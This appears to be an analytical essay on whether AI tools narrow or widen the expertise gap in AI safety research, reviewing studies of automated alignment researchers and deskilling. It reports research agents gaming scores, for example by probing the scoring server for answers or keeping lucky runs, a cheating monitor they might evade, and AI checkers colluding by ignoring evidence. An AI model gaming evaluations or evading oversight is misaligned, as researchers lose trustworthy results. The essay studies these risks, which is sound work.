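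*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) traces the difference to how people edited the AI's text. The marketing specialists knew what makes a web article work and could improve on the draft. The technology specialists tended to treat it like technical documentation. They made it shorter than search engines favour and deleted the lines inviting readers to act, so their changes often made the article worse. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. Some of the technology specialists might have done better to submit the AI's draft unchanged, as might the biology novices who scored lower than the models they were using.

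The experiment shows a gap that AI did not close, which is weaker than showing that AI widened it. The technology specialists may well have come closer to the analysts than they would have without AI. There were also only 12 analysts, so the benchmark they set is rather uncertain.

At IG, AI evened out performance in planning but left a gap in execution, whereas safety organisations expect AI to take over execution and leave planning to people. These labels are misleading because the gap depended on whether people could recognise good work. An outsider could fill in and judge the outline, which followed a template, but the writing involved dozens of small decisions about tone and emphasis. Some execution in safety research also requires the ability to recognise good work. In the invented project on realistic and obvious tests, the realistic prompts need some clutter, such as half-finished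 files and irrelevant emails. A software engineer new to the field might tidy up the AI's draft out of professional habit and so make the prompts look like tests again.

### Assigned tasks and free choice

In most of the experiments that found AI narrowed the gap, the organisers had already done the difficult part by picking a task that suited the AI and writing the instructions. Participants only had to accept a good answer, which weaker participants could do about as well as stronger ones. Judgement matters much more when people choose their own problems and have to sort good advice from bad.

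*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials at a university, divides the published results in a similar way, noting that where AI widened gaps or did harm, users decided for themselves what to accept and how far to rely on it. The support agents who used an AI tool could also ignore its suggestions, but the weaker agents gained the most, presumably because most of the suggestions were good. Freedom to choose seems to hurt weaker users mainly when the quality of the AI's output is mixed and they can't tell which parts are wrong.

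The ability to specify a task also matters. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which developers at a company did tasks with and without an agent. Overall, the agent did not help them finish more tasks, work faster or produce better solutions. It matched or beat unaided work on both days in only one task, which involved highly repetitive code that the developers already understood well. The study concludes that the agent was most useful when developers could say precisely what they wanted and only had the typing left to do. This is plausible, though the study was small.

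Imas and Shukla add that outside experiments, people also choose whether to use AI, and those who do tend to be ahead already. In Danish data on 18,000 workers, the people who took up ChatGPT had been earning more before it existed. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March index of Claude use that the top 20 countries' share of use per head had risen from 45% to 48%. This could affect who gets into safety research, since an applicant in a poorer country may have had much less practice with these tools.

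Among programmers, though, juniors often use AI more. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers in the Copilot trials were more likely to adopt the tool. The Danish workers were also slightly less likely to use ChatGPT with each additional year of experience. Lack of AI use is therefore unlikely to be what holds junior safety researchers back.

People who use AI more don't always gain more from it. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code and experienced ones in 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. Corvinus University estimates that the average productivity gain in the United States was 3.6% by the end of 2024.

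This conflicts with the Copilot trials' suggestive finding that juniors gained more, and it isn't clear which to believe. The trials assigned access at random, so they are better evidence about cause and effect. The GitHub study covers programmers in six countries working on projects of all kinds, where people have more freedom to choose badly. But it didn't assign programmers to use AI, and it measures productivity by the volume of code, which is a poor guide to quality. Both largely predate today's agents.

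Senior researchers can also choose whether to hand a task to a junior at all. Anthropic has reported that its alignment and safety staff use Claude to build visual displays of their data, a job outside their core expertise. A researcher with good judgement who can't build such a display can now get one from an agent. Agents are much less help to a newcomer who can build the display but doesn't yet know what to look for in the data. So even if AI raises a newcomer's output more than a senior's, it may make that output less valuable to the seniors who used to rely on it.

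Experience does not reliably predict who uses AI well, however. Experienced developers in METR's early-2025 trial were slower with AI than without it, although METR thinks AI probably helps developers more now. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), participating researchers found AI most helpful in the fields they knew least. One learned little new about operations management, her main subject, but a good deal about labour economics. These findings reflect how useful the help felt, and people are worst at spotting errors in subjects they don't know. The participants were also trained researchers, with habits of checking that a complete newcomer may lack. Still, learning which concepts exist in an unfamiliar field is a benefit that experts in that field don't need.

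The skill needed to benefit from AI may also be separate from knowledge of the subject. Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, reports a randomised trial in which people studied a technical subject by themselves, with either a language model or traditional resources. Those with the model did better on average, but some gained far more than others. Their ability to get useful answers out of the model, filter them and verify them predicted who would gain, while their university marks and prior knowledge of the subject did not. Giving people maps of the main concepts made the results less uneven.

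If the same holds in safety research, AI could open a gap between people who use it well and people who don't, with junior and senior researchers in both groups. A short course might close much of that gap, though it would be unlikely to close a gap in research judgement. But Anand's participants were learning established material, where answers can be checked in a textbook. A researcher usually has to know the subject to verify that an experiment supports a claim about a model's safety.

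## The case that automated research makes the gap matter less

On an outcome-gradable problem, an agent can propose a method, test it, look at the score and try again hundreds of times without a person's help. If it finds a better method than an experienced researcher would have found, it makes little difference whether a junior or a senior launched the agent. On this view, it isn't very important whether AI assistance helps juniors or seniors more, because both will stop doing that part of the work.

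The best evidence comes from two studies Anthropic published in 2026. Both gave agents a problem that could be graded by outcome and compared the agents' results with those of human researchers.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a version of this problem that they can run today, in which a weak language model stands in for the human supervisor and a stronger one for the smarter AI. The weak model labels training examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. In the worst case it learns the mistakes too, but ideally it works out what the task is about and does better than the weak model.

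In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described setting automated alignment researchers to work on this problem. The main task for the two models was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The study measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

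The "best possible accuracy" is what the strong model achieves when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. (The percentages are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main results.)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and got no higher than 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace, could share findings and code with the others, and could send its predictions to a server that returned a score.

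Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a slower rate, and scored 0.68. Others were stranger but still understandable. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have.

The comparison favored the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. The agents also had the code for the researchers' methods from the start, so they were building on that week of human work. But agent time is cheap, so the difference in hours may not matter much to a laboratory deciding how to get the problem solved.

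### Who chose the directions

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one suggestion was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

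Wen and colleagues measured this convergence by having Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy of the distribution. With nine agents, the entropy is zero if they all pursue the same family of ideas, and log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if each pursues a different one. Entropy fell quickly when the agents had no assigned directions but stayed high when they did.

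So people contributed something to the 0.97, though probably not much that required seniority. Many graduate students in machine learning could write a list with entries like "try reweighting the data". But when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of ideas in advance, agents working from that pool did much worse. This may be because Claude is bad at choosing which directions to explore, or because its ideas were specific, unlike the researchers' vague suggestions, and many of them sounded principled but didn't work. Giving the agents a vague list written by Claude would help distinguish these explanations.

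The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing than when they had no set procedure. Without one, they tended to run a small experiment to test the assumption behind an idea before committing to it. Wen and colleagues saw this repeatedly during development but did not confirm it at full scale.

### Gamed scores and uneven transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so the strong model could ignore its teacher. Others kept the luckiest of many random runs or used the scoring server to work out some of the correct answers. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to close such loopholes but did not predict the ones the agents found. They disqualified these entries, but doing so required them to understand what the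 score was supposed to measure.

To test whether the legitimate methods worked elsewhere, the researchers used the two best from the chat task to train models to judge mathematical answers and computer code. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses from before any training, which are much less accurate for code.

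The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well short of 0.97. They tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's existing knowledge, and they suspect that it failed. The result suggests that a near-perfect score on two small models is weak evidence about a commercial one, though one failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' methods can't work at scale.

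### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave newer agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of the literature that other agents had compiled. An agent would propose a way of training a small open model, train it for about half an hour and send it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score as the upper limit:

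gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Raising a model's honesty from 60% to 70%, for example, closes a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the fractions' product. Closing a quarter of the gap on both gives 0.25, while closing half of it on one and none on the other gives zero, although the ordinary average is the same. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

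On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. But the check for damage to the model's other abilities was fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed because drops of that size were within the margin of error.

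Chen and colleagues also paid human researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. The 28 participants had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and tested them on the same benchmarks.

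On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. If that means elapsed time for a team of five agents, the total is 32 agent-hours. At the study's figure of $4 per agent-hour, that would cost about $130, less than one hour of a researcher's time, though this excludes the hardware for training.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted written ideas and could not revise them after seeing the scores, while the agents could revise theirs for two days. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A first attempt can easily score zero, because failing to improve just one benchmark is enough. An experienced researcher who saw that result would change something and try again.

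The agents' score is also the best of about 150 methods, which biases it upwards. If all the methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 would score about five points above average by luck. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score about two points above average. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at leading companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop an idea.

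On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both built on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. At least one researcher had therefore found the right approach within a working day, and the agents' lead on deception probably came from refining their version of it. Still, refining a method takes up a large part of most research projects, and the agents did it for a few dollars an hour.

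### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when an experienced person tells them where to begin. They started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas. The agent had to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and could drop it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

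Of the two studies' results, this one bears most directly on the expertise gap. If agents do just as well without a starting idea from someone who has published on the problem, a junior researcher who has no such idea loses nothing by letting the agents choose. But the experiment had only about four runs of each kind per failure, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't test ideas from newcomers, and a bad one might have slowed the agents down, although they were free to abandon it.

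Chen and colleagues point out that the test doesn't show whether human ideas help in general, because every run in it began with a survey of human research. In a single run on sycophancy without the survey, agents closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% in a run with it. Agents may therefore still depend on experts' published work even when they don't need an expert's advice.

Different starting points helped a lot in April and not at all in August, which is a bit puzzling. One possible reason is that the later agents ran on a better model, had the literature survey and could see a leaderboard of everyone's methods. Differences between the problems may also explain it. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach, and results kept improving even though the range of ideas didn't widen. Trying varied approaches is probably less useful when the literature already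 contains one that works. A person's sense of where to look could be worth more on a new problem.

The human ideas weren't more original either, at least by a language model's ratings. On sycophancy and power seeking, they scored 36 and 41 for novelty, while the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. When Chen and colleagues made the agents discard unoriginal proposals, the winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In a separate audit of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

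The August study also made some progress on the problem of scale. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the research agent, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% in automated audits of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the agent was optimising for the same audit, so the 65% may make the agent's work look better than it was. Even so, this is much more encouraging than the half-point gain in April.

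### Automated research inside the companies

Both studies used problems that are easy to score. The companies' figures on their own research give a better idea of how much of the ordinary work agents now do, though most of that work is not safety research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, meaning that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that more than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at level 5.

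Anthropic based these estimates on about 15,000 tasks compiled from its internal records and messages. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation on a scale that Epoch AI calls quite subjective. A level 4 task still needs someone who can correct the AI. The rise from 1% to 26% shows that people do less of the work themselves, but they may need as much expertise as before to supervise it.

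OpenAI published comparable figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help and groups the tasks by how long a person would need.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
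| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents. The table understates the improvement if they now hand over harder tasks, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents get wrong.

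A detail in OpenAI's earlier post, from September, fits the view that expertise is becoming less important. Several teams held office hours for researchers who couldn't get their experiments to run, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents now seem to supply much of the troubleshooting knowledge that newcomers used to depend on experienced colleagues for.

But OpenAI, which has an automated research intern, is still adding people to safety research. It roughly estimates that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in working weeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reports that the company attributed the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

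METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential access to the company, also offers some outside evidence on whether this activity speeds up research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

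The finding is also about making models more capable, and benchmarks measure capability comparatively well. Anthropic notes in its summary of the April study that alignment research more often involves "fuzzier" problems. A doubling in the pace of capability research therefore doesn't imply a doubling for safety research.

### Taste and volume

People who doubt that agents can replace experienced researchers often say that models lack research taste. Anthropic answers that volume might make up for this, because agents can try many ideas, including ones that a person with good taste would have skipped. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste at all, if taste just means picking directions that turn out to work. A diverse enough set of attempts might find those directions just as well.

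When the measure of success is reliable, agents can make up for having worse ideas by testing more of them. If one in five of a senior researcher's ideas works and the researcher has time to test five, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If only three in a hundred of the agents' ideas work but they test 150, the chance is 1 − 0.97¹⁵⁰, or 99%.

The comparison changes if the measure also passes 5% of the ideas that don't work. Of the agents' 150 ideas, about 4.5 good ones and 7 bad ones then pass, so fewer than two in five of the ideas that pass are good. For the senior, one good idea and an average of 0.2 bad ones pass, so about five in six are good. The agents still have more good ideas, but someone now has to tell them apart from the bad ones, which takes the expertise that the agents were supposed to replace.

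An error rate of 5% would be optimistic for tasks that are hard to supervise. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems with good measures. They cite an argument associated with the UK's AI Security Institute that automated research is more dangerous where people can't detect its errors.

Even with good measures, some of the agents cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the August study (2.4%), mostly for running the same model repeatedly to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor was itself a copy of Claude, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might evade the monitor more often.

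### What is left for people

If this view is right, safety researchers will spend much less time inventing and testing methods, and more time building the measures that agents work towards. Wen and colleagues already call this the main bottleneck. Building these measures takes a lot of care. For the August study, researchers read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every candidate benchmark before accepting it. They also needed several benchmarks from different sources for each failure, because methods that the agents optimised on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

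People would also have to choose the problems. Agents have nothing to optimise if a failure hasn't been noticed or is too rare in current models for anyone to have written a test for it. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when an agent has been working for days. Each test for such a failure would take days instead of half an hour, and agents would lose much of their advantage in the number of tests they can run.

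Someone also has to interpret the results. A model that does better on a deception benchmark isn't necessarily more honest in use. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents could probably run the whole comparison of realistic and obvious tests described earlier, but no benchmark can settle what the difference means for safety.

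How much the gap shrinks therefore depends on whether a good measure already exists. In an invented example, a senior researcher needs 20 days to build a sound measure and 40 to find a method that does well on it, while a junior researcher needs 100 and 80. If agents cut the search for a method to two days for both, the junior researcher still takes 80 days longer when the measure has to be built, but no longer when it already exists.

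| | Senior | Junior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing measure, without agents | 40 days | 80 days | 2 |
| Existing measure, with agents | 2 days | 2 days | 1 |
| New measure, without agents | 60 days | 180 days | 3 |
| New measure, with agents | 22 days | 102 days | 4.6 |

The gap disappears when a measure already exists, because anyone can benefit from an expert's benchmark without being able to build it. When the researchers have to build their own, the junior saves more days than the senior, but the ratio between their times grows because most of the remaining work is what juniors are worst at. In its September post, OpenAI similarly argues that as research in general becomes more automated, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

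Agents might eventually take over some of this work too. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because a good solution could help train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as the planning of a research project. People could then use their own imperfect feedback to train an agent that judges such work better than they do. However, the solution would have to generalise across very different tasks, and the best method from April lost half its score when it was applied to code instead of chat.

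## The case that AI use erodes the expertise the field depends on

Researchers who can build a sound benchmark today learned to do so partly by writing experiment code, tracking down bugs and reading many model replies. Agents now do much of that work. The argument that this erodes expertise has four steps. People have to check AI's output because it is sometimes wrong. Checking takes skill. People gain and keep that skill by doing the work themselves. When AI does the work, they get less practice. If all four steps hold, the people who rely on AI most will gradually become the least able to supervise it.

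The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983, and regulators have since acted on similar worries. Gan and Gan (2026) describe some of the American rules in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. To keep an active licence, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI, calls the possible loss of expertise "a central dilemma".

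Checking an AI's work is especially hard to avoid in safety research. Safety researchers are trying to find out whether AI systems deserve trust, so they can't simply assume that the one helping them does. A company, by contrast, might stop checking its AI's marketing copy once the AI has been right often enough.

Experiments can test whether AI use leaves people less skilled, but experts and newcomers require different experiments. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test experienced people without AI, both before and after a period of using it. Newcomers have no earlier skill to lose, but they may fail to develop it. To detect that, researchers have to have two groups learn something new, one with AI and one without, and then test both groups without AI.

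Failure to form skill would also widen the gap in unaided skill, because newcomers would never learn to do things that seniors still can, such as debugging an experiment. Deskilling would narrow the gap if seniors forgot how to do these things, but that would be a loss for the field.

### Learning a new tool with AI

The main trial of whether AI use keeps people from forming skills is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It had 52 developers write two small programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once that none of them had used before. Anthropic, where the research took place, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone could search the web. They had up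 to 35 minutes to write the programs, then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. AI did help some people finish, since four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program and nobody with it did.

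The largest difference was on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors while working, a median of three compared with one for AI users. Some of these errors, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for it, came from misunderstanding how Trio works. People without AI had to work out what caused them, while most AI users never saw them. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the overall result, because the trial didn't assign errors at random and the breakdown by question type was exploratory. If it is right, using AI removes the practice that teaches people to find mistakes in AI-written code.

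Participants scored lower with AI at every level of coding experience. A senior safety researcher who takes up an unfamiliar technique with an agent's help may therefore learn it less well, even if their older skills are intact.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
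|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

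The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged 33%. But people chose how to use AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more able or more curious. If they would have scored 80% without AI, then even thoughtful use lowered their scores. The best score also comes from only two people. Anthropic says this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect.

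The session took about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, whereas someone who needed Trio at work would have many more chances to learn it. Participants also received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study the library. The trial had no group that got help from a human colleague, and a junior who gets answers that way might learn just as little. Cruces and colleagues found no loss of understanding in their Argentine trial, though it concerned a business case, not a new technical skill.

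Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because a user of an agent doesn't have to think of good questions. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. A random half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent met more of the requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

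All the students then had to add features with only the limited chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. After adjusting for the quality of that code, they did worse.

With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less well. Balepur and colleagues note that they tested whether students understood the code they had just submitted, not whether they had learned skills they could use elsewhere.

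### Experts who use AI regularly

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors there then worked with it on some days and without it on others.

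In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

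This was an observational study comparing two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. The workload, for example, rose. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies went from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) notes that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was about as large after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but Zhou thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways.

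Deskilling does not easily explain the results of the colonoscopies done with AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in trials than it is because doctors who are used to it do worse without it. But a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern by lowering detection both with and without AI.

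Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Lost attention should be easier to recover than lost skill, though it matters just as much to the patient.

Later research has not reproduced the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

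| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The difference between the first and last phases was not statistically significant for either group. Pedersen and colleagues think deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But the results may not conflict, because the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall to about 23%.

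The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI but showed no clear improvement afterwards, although an average of about 17 months had passed since the first phase. They might have learned more without AI, or they might already have stopped improving. We can't tell which, because the trial had no group that went without AI throughout.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. This counts against the idea that the loss appears whenever doctors alternate between working with and without AI. But as Pedersen and colleagues note, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the Polish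 finding as a "signal", short of a demonstrated effect, which seems about right.

Colonoscopy resembles safety research only loosely. Doctors make the same kind of visual search hundreds of times a year, and they still carry out the whole examination when they use AI. An agent can take over entire research tasks, which removes far more of the practice. Pilots may be a better comparison. Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence that pilots who rely on automation keep their physical flying skills better than the thinking skills that flying by hand requires. If researchers are similar, they might forget how to work out why an experiment failed sooner than they forget how to write code.

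### What Anthropic's staff say about their own skills

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. So at the time, most of the work still needed a person who could supervise it.

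Some were afraid of losing the ability to do that. One explained that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, and in doing so come to understand how the system works. Claude takes them straight to the problem, so they learn much less. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could still recall those details in conversation, but had to ask AI about tools learned more recently.

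Using Claude well requires coding skills that people may lose by using it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to do the work alone. A security engineer described a case in which Claude proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which a less experienced person might well have accepted.

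A senior engineer mainly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by programming "the hard way". They said that earlier in their career, they would have needed deliberate effort to keep learning instead of accepting whatever the model produced. Some staff occasionally do a task without AI to stay in practice. This may not be common, since many programmers elsewhere now avoid working without it.

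Other staff thought AI had helped them learn, because they could try ideas faster and work in areas they would once have avoided. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came to them with questions less often, but believed the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster.

Anthropic didn't measure anyone's skills. Its staff answered under their own names, and those with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The interviews show that people close to safety research take the problem seriously, but they don't show how common skill loss is. Claude has become much more capable since August 2025, so staff probably now get less practice than they described.

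### Whether the field can do without these skills

Several of Anthropic's staff accepted that they were losing skills and didn't mind. One said that the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". Another had lost only minor ones, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third rejected the idea of getting rusty, because it assumes that people will someday go back to coding without AI. Something similar happened when newer programming languages began to manage memory automatically and most programmers stopped learning to do it themselves.

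Some support for this view comes from medicine. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that got AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Patients seem to be better off while doctors have the AI, whatever happens to the doctors' unaided skill. But an editorial published with the study warned that AI might hide trainees' lack of skill until they have to work without it.

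In safety research, this reply depends on people being able to tell in advance which skills they will need for checking. Knowing the commands that draw a chart is probably not one of them. Reading model outputs one by one is harder to classify. It is tedious and an AI can do it in minutes, but a researcher who does it might notice that the scoring program misreads long outputs.

The comparison with programming languages also assumes that AI is about as reliable as a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the machine. A compiler follows fixed rules and very rarely makes a mistake, so hardly anybody needs to check its output. AI agents are much less predictable, and in Anthropic's experiments on automated research, some agents cheated to raise their scores.

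Even if lost skills can be recovered, they may come back too late. Gan and Gan describe an organisation that loses 10% of its checking skill each period and has to wait four periods before new training counts. To stay above the minimum skill it needs, it has to start with 37% more than that minimum (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37). A research team that has already let its skills fall to the minimum can't prevent a shortfall by promising to retrain.

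Others reply that AI can check AI, as Claude did when it monitored Anthropic's automated researchers. Researchers would still need expertise to establish that the checker works, and they would have to show that it doesn't share the blind spots of the AI it is checking. Two copies of the same model could easily make the same mistake. If a model were pursuing aims of its own, a second copy might deliberately ignore the evidence.

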